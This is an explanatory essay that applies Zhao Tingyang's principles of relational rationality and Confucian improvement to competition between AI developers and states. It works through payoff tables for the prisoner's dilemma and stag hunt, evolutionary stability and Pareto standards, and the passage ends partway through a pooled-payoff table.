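# Relational rationality and Confucian improvement as answers to an AI race

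## AI races, cooperation games and Zhao Tingyang

The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang has proposed two principles for dealings between rivals. Relational rationality puts reducing mutual hostility ahead of pursuing one's own exclusive interest. Confucian improvement is a standard for judging change, under which one party improves if and only if all the others improve too. Both belong to his modern theory of *tianxia*, an ancient Chinese term that literally means "all under heaven". Zhao developed them for world politics, but they are also relevant to competition in artificial intelligence (AI). The heads of some leading AI companies now say they want to move more slowly but worry about what competitors will do if they slow down alone. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked on similar problems since the 1950s and have their own remedies.

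### Zhao Tingyang and tianxia

Zhao is a professor of philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution in Beijing. His first major work on tianxia, *The Tianxia System* (2005), became a Chinese-language bestseller. According to the international-relations website E-IR, he was the first Chinese intellectual to make tianxia a buzzword in that field. In 2021 the University of California Press published *All under Heaven*, Joseph Harroff's English translation of a later book.

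The theory starts from the Zhou, a small kingdom that overthrew the Shang dynasty in the eleventh century BCE and then had to work out how to govern many others. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance*, Zhao's first major statement in English, the Zhou let each state govern itself, tied the states together through shared rituals, and made membership worth more than staying outside. The arrangement ended in 221 BCE, when the Qin unified China under a centralised state. Zhao does not offer this as strict history. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records a November 2019 discussion of his work at the Free University of Berlin, where he said that the Zhou created the concept and that the theory was his own invention.

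Zhao wants to apply the old concept of tianxia to present-day politics. In *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, he calls today's world a "Hobbesian chaos", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who described life without government as a war of all against all. States deal with one another through deterrence, sanctions and war, and Zhao told the Berlin meeting that these methods have never resolved a deep conflict. He would leave national governments in charge of domestic affairs and add a layer above them for problems that no country can solve alone. He named AI as one such problem, along with nuclear weapons and climate change, and said he could already hear the footsteps of a new despotism that would rule through technology.

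The theory rests on three "constitutional concepts". Internalisation of the world means that every people and every country belongs to one shared system, so there are no outsiders to be harmed by what insiders do. Relational rationality puts minimising mutual hostility before maximising one's exclusive interest. Zhao contrasts it with individual rationality, which means choosing whatever best serves one's own interest, given what others do. Confucian improvement requires that gains reach everyone at once. It adapts Confucius's saying that a person who wishes to be established helps others to be established. Zhao calls it "Confucian optimality" in *Tianxia*, his exchange with Régis Debray, while Harroff's translation uses "Confucian amelioration".

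Debray, a French political philosopher and a friend of Zhao's, doubts that such a system could do without a ruler, because any federation needs a federator. He also asks whether a Chinese peace would simply replace the American one. Zhao says that tianxia would have no place for a king, because the system itself is king. He compares it to Switzerland, where the centre coordinates and the president has very little power. The historian Peter Zarrow (2025), in a review of *All under Heaven*, accepts that Zhao is not seeking Chinese dominance but complains that he "says virtually nothing about how to reach that goal" of a peaceful world order. Zhao half concedes the point. He told the Berlin meeting that he lacked the wisdom to supply a practical strategy and had established only a theoretical starting point. Anyone who wants to apply his principles to a particular conflict therefore has to work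 out much of the practical strategy themselves.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and improvement

Zhao himself uses game theory. In *A Political Philosophy of World*, he argues that the most developed countries press their values on everyone else, while less developed ones resist to defend their local interests. He says these two strategies together produce a "disappointing Nash's equilibrium" that blocks any progress towards peace.

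A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It covers everything the player cares about, which can include money, safety or the fate of the other player. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is stable but need not be good for anyone. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If it makes every party better off, it is a *strict Pareto improvement*.

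The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case in which the stable outcome is worse for both players than another possible outcome. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
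| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to cooperate, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so A should defect. If A expects B to defect, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A should again defect. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Both would get 3 if they cooperated, a strict Pareto improvement that neither can bring about alone. Trust does not help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

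The stag hunt is a different kind of problem. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. The legal scholar Luise Müller raised this example with Zhao in Berlin when she described relational rationality as a strategy for cooperative games.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
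| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag is the cooperative choice. If B hunts stag, A does best to join in, for 4 instead of 3. If B hunts hare, A does best to hunt hare too, for 3 instead of 0. The game therefore has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both players prefer the stag, and neither has a reason to abandon a partner who is sure to cooperate, but doubt about the partner can still lead them to hunt hare. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* to A on average, while hunting hare is worth 3 whatever B does. A does at least as well by hunting stag only if *p* is at least 75%. Two hunters who each put the chance at 70% will both hunt hare, even though neither bears the other any ill will.

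The stag hunt also shows why economists distinguish strict Pareto improvements from ordinary ones. Suppose A hunts stag and gets 0 while B hunts hare and gets 3. If A switches to hare, both get 3. This is a Pareto improvement, but not a strict one, because B gains nothing. Nor is it a Confucian improvement in Zhao's sense, which requires B to gain too.

### Why an AI race resembles these games

An AI race is a rivalry in which states or firms are each tempted to cut back on safety in the hope of building powerful AI first. The pressure on firms is largely commercial. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI more dangerous. The pressure on states comes from fear of a rival's power. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes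 a struggle between the United States, China, middle powers and large technology companies over whose vision of the world order will prevail, and adds that none of them has a clear idea of what winning would look like. Some commentators dislike the word "race". *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang 2026), in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without letting rivalry harden into permanent confrontation.

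Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise use for its next model. It includes testing systems before release, holding them back while engineers build safeguards, and protecting them against theft. A developer that skips some of this work can move ahead of one that does not. If both skip it, neither gains much of a lead, and both face a higher chance of an accident, misuse, or a system that people cannot control. This can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma in which two careful developers get 3 each and two reckless ones get 1 each. If only one is reckless, it gets 5 and the careful one gets 0. These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The link to Zhao is also a reconstruction. He has written about AI, but no known work of his formally models an AI race.

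Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a reckless victory is worth to the winner. A Chinese-language article by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing the development of AI"), describes an essay of 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to the article, they say they would rather give up superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, than build it at the cost of human control. If they mean it and their competitors feel the same, a careful joint outcome is worth more to each developer than a reckless win, and the race is a stag hunt. Each developer would then hold back as long as it trusted the others to do so. If they do not mean it, no reassurance will be enough, because a developer would be tempted to defect even if it trusted the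 others completely. Public statements do little to settle the question, since a company that intended to defect would have every reason to make the same ones.

The payoff for being careful alone is also disputed, at least in the case of the United States and China. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that if the democracies slow down by more than their current lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". On that view, a side that cooperates alone gets a payoff close to 0. Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the obstacle is less a gap in capability than anxiety about China, sustained by selective evidence.

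ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses estimates to challenge the same assumption. It puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slower leader would give its followers less to copy, so a moderate American slowdown would probably shrink the American lead without eliminating it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they depend on how much of China's progress comes from following. If they are right, slowing down alone is less damaging, which in the stag hunt means a higher payoff for hunting stag alone. Raising that payoff from 0 to 2, for example, lowers the confidence a hunter needs in the other's cooperation from 75% to 50%.

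### The race in late 2026

At the end of 2026 the leading AI companies are slowing some of their work while still competing. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising 81.3 billion dollars by UA.News's count. Eleven days later it announced that it had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of learning from data, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledge the competitive disadvantage of such delays, and that Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The four biggest developers had already endorsed a slower pace in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Governments have moved less. At a summit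 in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", whereas Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). The two did agree that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their dispute over American limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China remains open (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

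### What Zhao's ideas would have to add

Game theorists know several ways to sustain cooperation among self-interested players. If the players will meet again, they can punish defection in later rounds. A court or a government can enforce a contract. A player with a reputation for keeping promises attracts better partners. Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at the University of Kassel, challenged Zhao on this point in Berlin. He cited J. L. Mackie and David Gauthier, two philosophers who argued that a self-interested person can escape the prisoner's dilemma by following basic rules of conduct, because doing so earns others' trust and avoids exclusion from their joint projects. Pfannkuche asked what relational rationality can do that individual rationality cannot if this argument works.

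Müller had a related worry about Confucian improvement, which is meant to benefit everyone provided that everyone cooperates. She wanted to know what would make them cooperate: a central power, altruism, or some process by which cooperation arises and lasts on its own.

Zhao's principles could meet these challenges by changing what the players in one of the two tables would choose, through some means other than repetition, reputation and enforcement. They might also meet them by showing what the tables leave out. Each table gives payoffs only for its two players, but most of the people an unsafe AI system could harm are not building one, and neither table includes their losses.

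## Relational rationality and the imitation test

Zhao defends relational rationality with two main arguments. First, Zhao claims that people exist only in relation to other people, and concludes that anyone who wants to last must first make sure that others are safe too. Second, Zhao imagines selfish players who copy whatever works, and concludes that hostility stops being an advantage once everyone has adopted it. The second argument is about payoffs, so it can be checked using the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

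### From coexistence to mutual safety

*The Ontology of Coexistence* (Zhao, 2012) begins by separating the world of things, which scientists study, from the world that people make by acting. Zhao proposes "I do, therefore I am" in place of René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", in which Descartes found certainty. A person can think alone, but whatever a person does involves others, who have to support it, accept it or give it meaning. Zhao concludes that "coexistence precedes existence", meaning that people's relations make them who they are and are not added to a life they already have.

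This changes what counts as self-interest. Zhao says that the best things an individual can have are usually shared, such as family happiness, friendship, trust and respect, which nobody can divide up and enjoy alone. Someone who pursues only exclusive gains is therefore bad at pursuing their own good. In the interview *Tianxia system for a future world and peace in the future*, Zhao (2024) still uses the phrase "exclusive interest" when he defines relational rationality, which leaves room for interests that others can share.

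At the Berlin meeting, Müller asked whether the conditions of fair coexistence follow from the logic of cooperation itself. According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhao replied that language gave people the word "not", which let them imagine that things could be otherwise, so how to live became a choice. He argued that beings who are aware of their own existence want to go on existing, and that they can exist only with others. They therefore need a strategy for lasting alongside other people. Zhao thinks the best one is to avoid risk by securing mutual safety first, which puts reducing hostility above private gain.

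The weakest step is the one from living with others to securing *mutual* safety. Everyone needs some other people, but it does not follow that anyone needs a particular rival. Soldiers depend on one another for their lives while they try to destroy the enemy. Someone who wants to survive has an obvious reason to secure their own safety, but they have a similar reason to secure a rival's safety only if a frightened rival is dangerous or if they would lose something if the rival disappeared.

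Zhao concedes part of this. Chen (2022), in *国际关系学的“关系转向”* ("The 'relational turn' in International Relations"), reports that Zhao follows Xunzi, a Confucian thinker of the third century BCE, who held that no individual can survive alone. On this view, human beings start out cooperating, and conflict begins when they have to divide what they have produced together. But Zhao accepts that Hobbes's war of all against all describes relations between groups, such as states. The coexistence argument is therefore most convincing for people who already share a society. Between states, tianxia would have to create the conditions the argument describes.

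### Three kinds of rationality

Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, took Zhao to mean that individual rationality has to develop into collective rationality. Zhao answered that he was adding a kind of rationality without replacing any existing one. Kant had divided reason into pure reason and practical reason, which concerns what to do. Zhao says economists, political scientists and game theorists then narrowed practical reason to the calculation of one's own interest. He wants to widen it again without returning to Kant, whose moral demands he considers too weak for most real situations.

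Zhao's fuller version of practical reason has at least three parts. Individual rationality serves a person's own interest. Collective rationality is what a community needs when it makes decisions together. Relational rationality is for resolving conflict and hostile behaviour, and balances the selfishness of individual rationality. Zhao says the three are independent, and that none can replace another or be reduced to it. He considered adding communicative rationality, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes as reaching agreement through honest argument. He left it out because he sees it as individual rationality applied to conversation.

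The prisoner's dilemma helps to explain why Zhao wants a third kind of rationality. Individual rationality leads both players to defect. Collective rationality would lead both to cooperate, but it assumes a group that already makes decisions together, which two rivals are not. Relational rationality is meant for parties who have to deal with each other before they form such a group. Zhao also doubts that better reasoning is enough for them. He told Gosepath that serious conflicts expose a gulf between hearts more than a difference between minds, and in 2012 he argued that people can understand each other perfectly and still refuse to accept each other.

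Chen explains that Qin Yaqing, a Chinese scholar of international relations, uses "relational rationality" differently, to mean that relationships determine what counts as rational.

Zhao's list leaves open what to do when the three kinds of rationality conflict. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, Zhao says that relational rationality should have priority over individual rationality in politics and economics, but he does not say how strict the priority is. If any reduction in hostility outweighed any loss, a country would have to give in to every demand that a neighbour was angry enough to make. Zhao does not seem to want this. According to Chen, Zhao would secure the relationship first because this protects each party's interests better. That reading is more sensible, but it makes relational rationality harder to distinguish from far-sighted self-interest.

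### The imitation test

Zhao presents the imitation test in the same article, which he wrote for a general readership. The thought experiment starts from assumptions unfavourable to him. Every player is selfish and lives in a Hobbesian state of nature. Players copy any strategy they see succeed, so a new strategy gives its inventor an advantage only until the others learn it. Eventually all the players know all the successful strategies and have become "equally smart or equally stupid". Each strategy then brings only what it brings when everyone uses it.

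Zhao calls a strategy irrational if it defeats itself once everyone imitates it, and rational if it still brings positive rewards. He expects hostility to fail because it provokes retaliation. A strategy that puts coexistence first gives nobody a reason to retaliate, and he claims that no other strategy can withstand universal imitation.

A country that raises tariffs, for example, may gain while its neighbours keep their markets open, but once they raise theirs, it loses export sales and may be worse off than before. In 2009 Zhao used an earlier form of the test against political thinking that begins with separate individuals or nations and ends in empire, which he expected to backfire if every nation imitated it. In 2012 he called a related idea the principle of "no negative retribution". He lists military competition, trade wars, financial fraud and pollution among the strategies it casts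 doubt on. The test resembles Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, but Zhao objects that a principle can satisfy Kant's rule and still fail to benefit everyone.

Zhao attaches no payoffs to the test, so applying it to the two tables is a reconstruction. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5. If the other player copies the defection, both get 1, whereas two cooperators get 3 each. Defection looks self-defeating, even though 1 is still a "positive reward". The sign of a payoff doesn't matter, because adding 10 to every payoff would leave the players' choices unchanged, so the reward has to be compared with something. The natural comparison is between what each strategy brings when everyone uses it, and on that basis cooperation does better, with 3 against 1.

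The stag hunt is a harder case for Zhao's test. Someone who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so universal imitation does hare hunters no harm. Hunting hare therefore passes the test as he states it, even though each hunter would get 4 if both hunted stag. The test identifies only strategies that stop working when others copy them, so it misses the mistrust that keeps hunters from the stag.

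### "1+1=3"

Zhao and colleagues record an exchange in which Pfannkuche asked what relational rationality adds. Zhao answered with deliberately odd arithmetic. He said self-interested players can reach three kinds of result. A fair division is 1+1=2, which is good but almost impossible, because no rules are completely fair to everyone. Mutual destruction is 1−1=0. A winner taking everything is 2+0=2, although he allowed that 1.8+0.2 might be more realistic.

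Relational rationality aims at 1+1=3, because a good relationship can produce benefits that neither party would have alone. Zhao's first example was love. Since true love is rare, he added friendship and cooperation between people who trust each other completely, which brings the cost of doing business close to zero and opens up new opportunities. He thought the greatest advantage of relational rationality was that it excludes the worst possibilities, war and conflict.

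Zhao also described customs from traditional Chinese villages. Neighbours helped one another put up the frames and roofs of their houses for free. At harvest time they took turns working in each other's fields so that nobody missed the season, without counting who had benefited more. Friends gave newlyweds money for the things they would need. A return gift did not have to match the original in value, because its purpose was to build a close relationship, not to complete a transaction. Zhao said he had thought of these examples on the spot and they might not be the best. He added that since capitalism spread in China in the 1990s, such customs have gradually faded or people have come to see them as a burden on their freedom.

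The arithmetic understates what accounts of individual rationality already cover. Game theorists routinely describe situations in which cooperation creates extra value. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 6 between them, a defector and a victim get 5, and two defectors get 2. The stag hunt is similar. The payoff tables already include the larger total, but the players lack a way to reach it, and calling that total 3 does not give them one.

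Zhao's point is stronger if the players value the relationship for its own sake. Suppose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma brings each player friendship or trust worth an extra 3 points. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 6, more than the 5 from cheating them, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Any bonus above 2 has this effect. The villagers may have valued closeness for its own sake. But they also expected to live beside one another for decades and would have remembered who hadn't helped to raise a roof, so ordinary self-interest could have produced the same behaviour. The decline of the customs fits both explanations, because people who can hire builders and move away have less need of their neighbours' goodwill and may also care less about it.

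### Is the coexistence strategy stable?

Zhao goes beyond saying that coexistence passes the imitation test and calls tianxia the best conception of "an undefeatable strategy or a stable evolutionary strategy". Evolutionary stability is a precise concept that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 while trying to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death.

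Imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Nearly all of them use strategy S, and a few newcomers use a different strategy, T. Strategy S is *evolutionarily stable* if newcomers using any such T do worse than everyone else, so that T cannot spread. Let E(S, T) stand for the payoff to someone who uses S against someone who uses T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of these conditions holds:

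- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so S does better against the majority than T does.
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so the two do equally well against the majority, but S does better against the newcomers.

Zhao does not work through this definition, but the tables give the payoffs needed to do so. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails both conditions, because a defector gets 5 from a cooperator and another cooperator gets only 3. In a population with 99% cooperators, the cooperators average 2.97 and the defectors 4.96. Zhao's players copy success, so they will copy the defectors, and they will keep doing so because defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same population. Copying stops only when everyone defects and gets 1, even though Zhao's test rejects defection.

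| Strategy | Payoff if everyone uses it | Payoff to one player who switches | Passes the imitation test | Evolutionarily stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (prisoner's dilemma) | 3 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Defect (prisoner's dilemma) | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Hunt stag (stag hunt) | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Hunt hare (stag hunt) | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The imitation test compares situations in which everyone acts alike, while stability depends on whether one player can gain by acting differently. Zhao's claim is correct for hunting stag but false for cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma.

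Zhao's claim can hold, but only if players will meet again and cooperators stop cooperating with anyone who cheats them. He already relies on retaliation when he writes that everyone can live only if they let others live, and that otherwise everyone will suffer "unbearable retaliation". But a game with one round has no later move in which to retaliate. Suppose two players meet for ten rounds, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If neither ever cheats, each gets 30. Someone who defects from the start against such a player gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Constant defection can no longer spread through a population of players who retaliate this way.

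This repair has limits that are well studied in the theory of repeated games. If the players know that the tenth round is the last, someone who cheats only in that round gets 32, so the players must not know when the game will end. The retaliating strategy is also not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. People who always cooperate do just as well among retaliators, and if they become common enough, defectors can prosper again. But the strategy does resist constant defectors, which is what Zhao most needs.

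Retaliation also has to come quickly. If the victim takes six rounds to respond, the defector gets 5 six times and 1 four times, for a total of 34, more than the 30 from honest cooperation. Imitation has the same weakness, because copying the defector is a form of retaliation. Zhao's test describes what happens after the copying is complete, but a player may care mainly about what it can win before then. A developer that cut back on safety would have little to fear from imitation if it expected to secure a permanent lead before its rivals caught up. ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese developers does not settle whether that is possible, because the answer depends on what a developer could do with those months.

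Victims must also be strong enough to hit back. Gosepath pointed out that if one member of a system could dominate the others for a long time, keeping them down would be its rational choice. Zhao agreed about the danger, but replied that morality exists only where everyone is weak, and that human beings are lucky enough to be in that position. In the 2024 interview, Zhao similarly says of states that dominance may defeat itself where people are accustomed to hurting each other. Both points assume that the powerful are vulnerable, so the argument that hostility must backfire would fail for a country or company that could protect itself from everyone else.

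Zhao's historical model ran into this problem. The Zhou government could send punitive expeditions against states that broke the common law. It had six divisions of troops, while a large state had three and smaller states had two or one, so two large states together could match it. Zhao wrote in 2009 that the system declined because the centre had too little power to cope with the stronger states' ambitions, and he remarked that it was "too good to exist". The Zhou had deliberately limited the centre's power to keep it from becoming oppressive, which left it too weak to deter the stronger states. To be stable, relational rationality would need some readiness to be hostile, even though it aims to minimise hostility.

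### Whose risk?

Zhao also says that aversion to risk is "much stronger" under relational rationality than under individual rationality. In both tables, an individual player who wants to avoid the worst result will not cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, that player will defect, because a defector gets at least 1 and a cooperator may get 0. In the stag hunt, the player will hunt hare, because a hare hunter is sure of 3 and a stag hunter may get 0.

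Greater caution makes the problem worse. Suppose the numbers in the stag hunt are kilograms of meat, and a cautious hunter values meat at the square root of its weight, so each extra kilogram matters less than the one before. Four kilograms are then worth 2 to the hunter, and three are worth about 1.73. The hunter now needs to be about 87% sure that the other will cooperate before going after the stag, up from 75%.

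Zhao's remark makes sense if the players judge risk jointly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator gets 0. In the stag hunt, both hunters get 4 if they hunt the stag together, and in every other case at least one of them gets 3 or less. Two players who chose an outcome together and wanted to protect whichever of them did worst would cooperate in both games. This fits what Zhao said in Berlin, where the risk to avoid was a threat to *mutual* safety. But a player who decides alone controls only their own move. Cooperation is the safe choice only if the other player reasons the same way, and Müller asked what would make them do so.

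In another exchange in Berlin, Zhao used risk aversion in its ordinary, individual sense while discussing the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. Zhao argued that strictly cautious people in that position would choose equal shares for everyone. Each person's caution there protects all the others, because anyone might turn out to be the worst off. Rivals know which side they are on, so one side's caution can easily endanger the other.

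Individual caution favours cooperation when mutual hostility is the worst outcome. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma changes only in that mutual defection now causes a disaster worth −10 to each player. The worst outcome for a defector is then −10 and for a cooperator 0, so a cautious player cooperates without any joint judgement. Nuclear war is one example, and an AI system that nobody can control could be another. Even then, a player who is more than about 83% sure that the other will cooperate does better on average by defecting. Whether an AI race resembles this game or the original prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the competitors think a disaster is and how bad they expect it to be.

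## Confucian improvement compared with Pareto improvement

Zhao's other principle, Confucian improvement, turns a saying of Confucius into a condition that anyone can check with numbers. As a test of outcomes, it matches a concept economists already use, but it is more distinctive as a rule for designing institutions.

### From the saying to the standard

The saying comes from passage 6.30 of the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's conversations compiled by his followers. The disciple Zigong asks whether someone who helped all the people would count as humane. Confucius replies that this would take a sage, and that even the legendary kings Yao and Shun found it hard. He then says, more modestly, that humane people who wish to be established establish others, and those who wish to get on help others to get on. In James Legge's nineteenth-century translation, such people "seek" to establish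 others too. Read this way, the saying is about a good person's motives.

Zhao thinks the usual translations mislead readers. Zhao and colleagues give his preferred English version as "to be established iff let others established", followed by a parallel line about improvement. "Iff" means "if and only if". This version omits the Chinese word for "wish", so the saying concerns what happens to people instead of what they want. It also makes the link run both ways, which rules out a humane person succeeding without helping anyone, a possibility that Legge's translation allows. The original wording gives little support for such a strict condition. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that his principle develops Confucius's further, so the standard has to be judged on its own merits, whatever Confucius meant.

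Zhao had worked out a version for two parties by 2008, when he published an article that first called it the "harmony strategy" and then renamed it in Confucius's honour. Party X gains if and only if party Y necessarily gains too, and the same holds in reverse. Since Y can gain only when X does, Y's best strategy is to help X. Zhao contrasted this with "live and let live", which requires only that people leave each other alone.

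Zhao's later definitions cover any number of parties. In *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, a 2024 interview with the sociologist Sari Hanafi, he says that "one improves if-and-only-if all others improve". He adds that if anyone gets a Pareto improvement, everyone does. Pfannkuche had asked in Berlin what it could mean for everyone to get one. The question is fair because a Pareto improvement describes a whole group's situation, not one member's. The most natural interpretation is that every member must gain.

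### Five changes from the same starting point

A small example shows how the standards differ. Zhao does not give one, so this is a reconstruction. Parties A, B and C start with 4 units each, written (4, 4, 4), of something like money that they can hand to one another.

Zhao claims that his standard is better than both Pareto improvement and *Kaldor–Hicks efficiency*, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never do. When payoffs can be transferred like money, the total has to rise. A government uses this test when it approves a railway because the benefits to passengers exceed the losses to everyone else, including people who lose their homes.

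| Change from (4, 4, 4) to | Total | Pareto improvement | Confucian improvement | Kaldor–Hicks test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (9, 4, 4) | 17 | Yes | No | Yes |
| (10, 4.1, 4.1) | 18.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (9, 9, 3) | 21 | No | No | Yes |
| (3, 3, 3) | 9 | No | Only if losses are allowed | No |

The move from (4, 4, 4) to (9, 4, 4) is a Pareto improvement because A gains 5 and nobody loses, but it does not meet Zhao's standard because B and C gain nothing.

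In the move to (9, 9, 3), A and B gain 10 between them and C loses 1. If A and B each gave C 1, the result would be (8, 8, 5), which meets all three standards. The Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that they could compensate C, so it allows C to end up with 3. Zhao's standard and Pareto's both rule this out.

The move to (10, 4.1, 4.1) is a Confucian improvement even though A gains 60 times as much as B or C, and A's share of the total rises from a third to about 55%. In Berlin, Gosepath agreed that Confucian improvement is better than Pareto improvement, which he found too weak, but objected that neither ensures equal gains or equal well-being. Zhao accepted this but defended the lack of guaranteed equality, warning that equality in everything might bring a "heat death" of civilisation, a reference to the hypothesis that the universe will run down to a uniform state. His warning applies to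 complete equality, which Gosepath had not asked for, and does not justify giving A 6 and the others 0.1.

The last row shows a gap in the wording. An "if and only if" statement is true when its parts are both true or both false. If everyone falls to 3, "A improves" and "all the others improve" are both false, so the condition holds. It also holds at (4, 4, 2), where nobody gains and only C is harmed. Zhao obviously does not want to call these improvements, so the definition must also rule out losses and require that somebody benefits. Only changes in which everyone gains will then qualify.

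### A familiar concept

As a way of ranking outcomes, Confucian improvement is the same as strict Pareto improvement, a change in which everyone gains. Zhao accurately described it in 2008 as a strengthened Pareto improvement, but economists had already strengthened the concept in the same way.

The difference between the strict and ordinary versions is often small in practice. If A gives B and C 0.5 each out of its gain, (9, 4, 4) becomes (8, 4.5, 4.5), and everyone is better off than at the start. Giving them 0.01 each would also be enough. The difference matters more when A cannot transfer its gain, such as better health.

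A stricter standard also blocks more changes. Suppose scientists find a cure for a disease that only A's people suffer from, and it leaves B and C no worse off. This is a Pareto improvement, but B and C could reject it under Zhao's standard because they gain nothing. Each party can veto even changes that do it no harm, and can demand something in return for its consent. Zhao might welcome this, since it would force A to share.

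But the veto becomes a serious obstacle as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of gaining from a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that everyone gains is 73% with three parties and 12% with twenty. With the 193 member states of the United Nations, it is less than one in a hundred million. In practice, the parties' gains are not independent, and negotiators can add something for those who would miss out. Still, the problem is worst for a system meant to include every people.

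Zhao told Gosepath he hoped Confucian improvement would help avoid several problems he blames on individualism, including the "tragedy of the anticommons". This happens when so many people have the right to block the use of a resource that nobody can use it, so giving everyone a veto could easily cause it.

Whether everyone gains at the same time also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose A, B and C all start at 4 and rise to 9 one after another. Each step is a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one, though the three steps together are a Confucian improvement. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms from the late 1970s, argued that some people should be allowed to get rich first because they would help others follow. Whether that policy meets Zhao's standard depends on whether one judges each stage or the whole plan. People who agree to wait need some assurance that their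 turn will come.

In his article for a general readership, Zhao also proposes a "Confucian optimum" as an alternative to "Pareto optimal", which he calls "self-interest-driven". An outcome is Pareto optimal if no Pareto improvement is possible, regardless of how the parties got there or what motivated them. Zhao does not define his own optimum as precisely. By analogy, it would be an outcome from which no available change would make everyone better off. This standard is easier to meet than Pareto optimality because fewer changes count as improvements. Suppose the only available change from (4, 4, 4) is to (9, 4, 4), and A cannot share the gain. Then (4, 4, 4) is already a Confucian optimum, but it is not Pareto optimal, because A could gain 5 at nobody's expense.

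### A rule for institutions

Zhao's definition requires more than strict Pareto improvement. In Berlin, as in 2008, he said that when one person's interests improve, everyone else's must *necessarily* improve too. A group might reach (5, 5, 5) by luck, so to find out whether one member could have gained without the others, one would have to look at the rules and at what else could have happened under them. In the exchange that Zhao and Debray record, Zhao says that his standard "requires institutional arrangements that allow for improvement for everyone simultaneously".

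This suggests a more ambitious reading, in which an institution meets the standard if its rules tie the members' payoffs together so that nobody can gain alone. Zhao's example in the same exchange is the coronavirus pandemic, in which no one was safe unless everyone was. Infection ties people's interests together without any institution, but only loosely. A country with vaccines was safer than one without, even while the virus was spreading elsewhere.

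The prisoner's dilemma shows what a tighter connection could do. Zhao does not work this out, so the arithmetic is again a reconstruction. If the players pool their winnings and split them equally, then when only one defects, each gets 2.5, instead of the defector getting 5 and the other player 0.

| Prisoner's dilemma with pooled winnings | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
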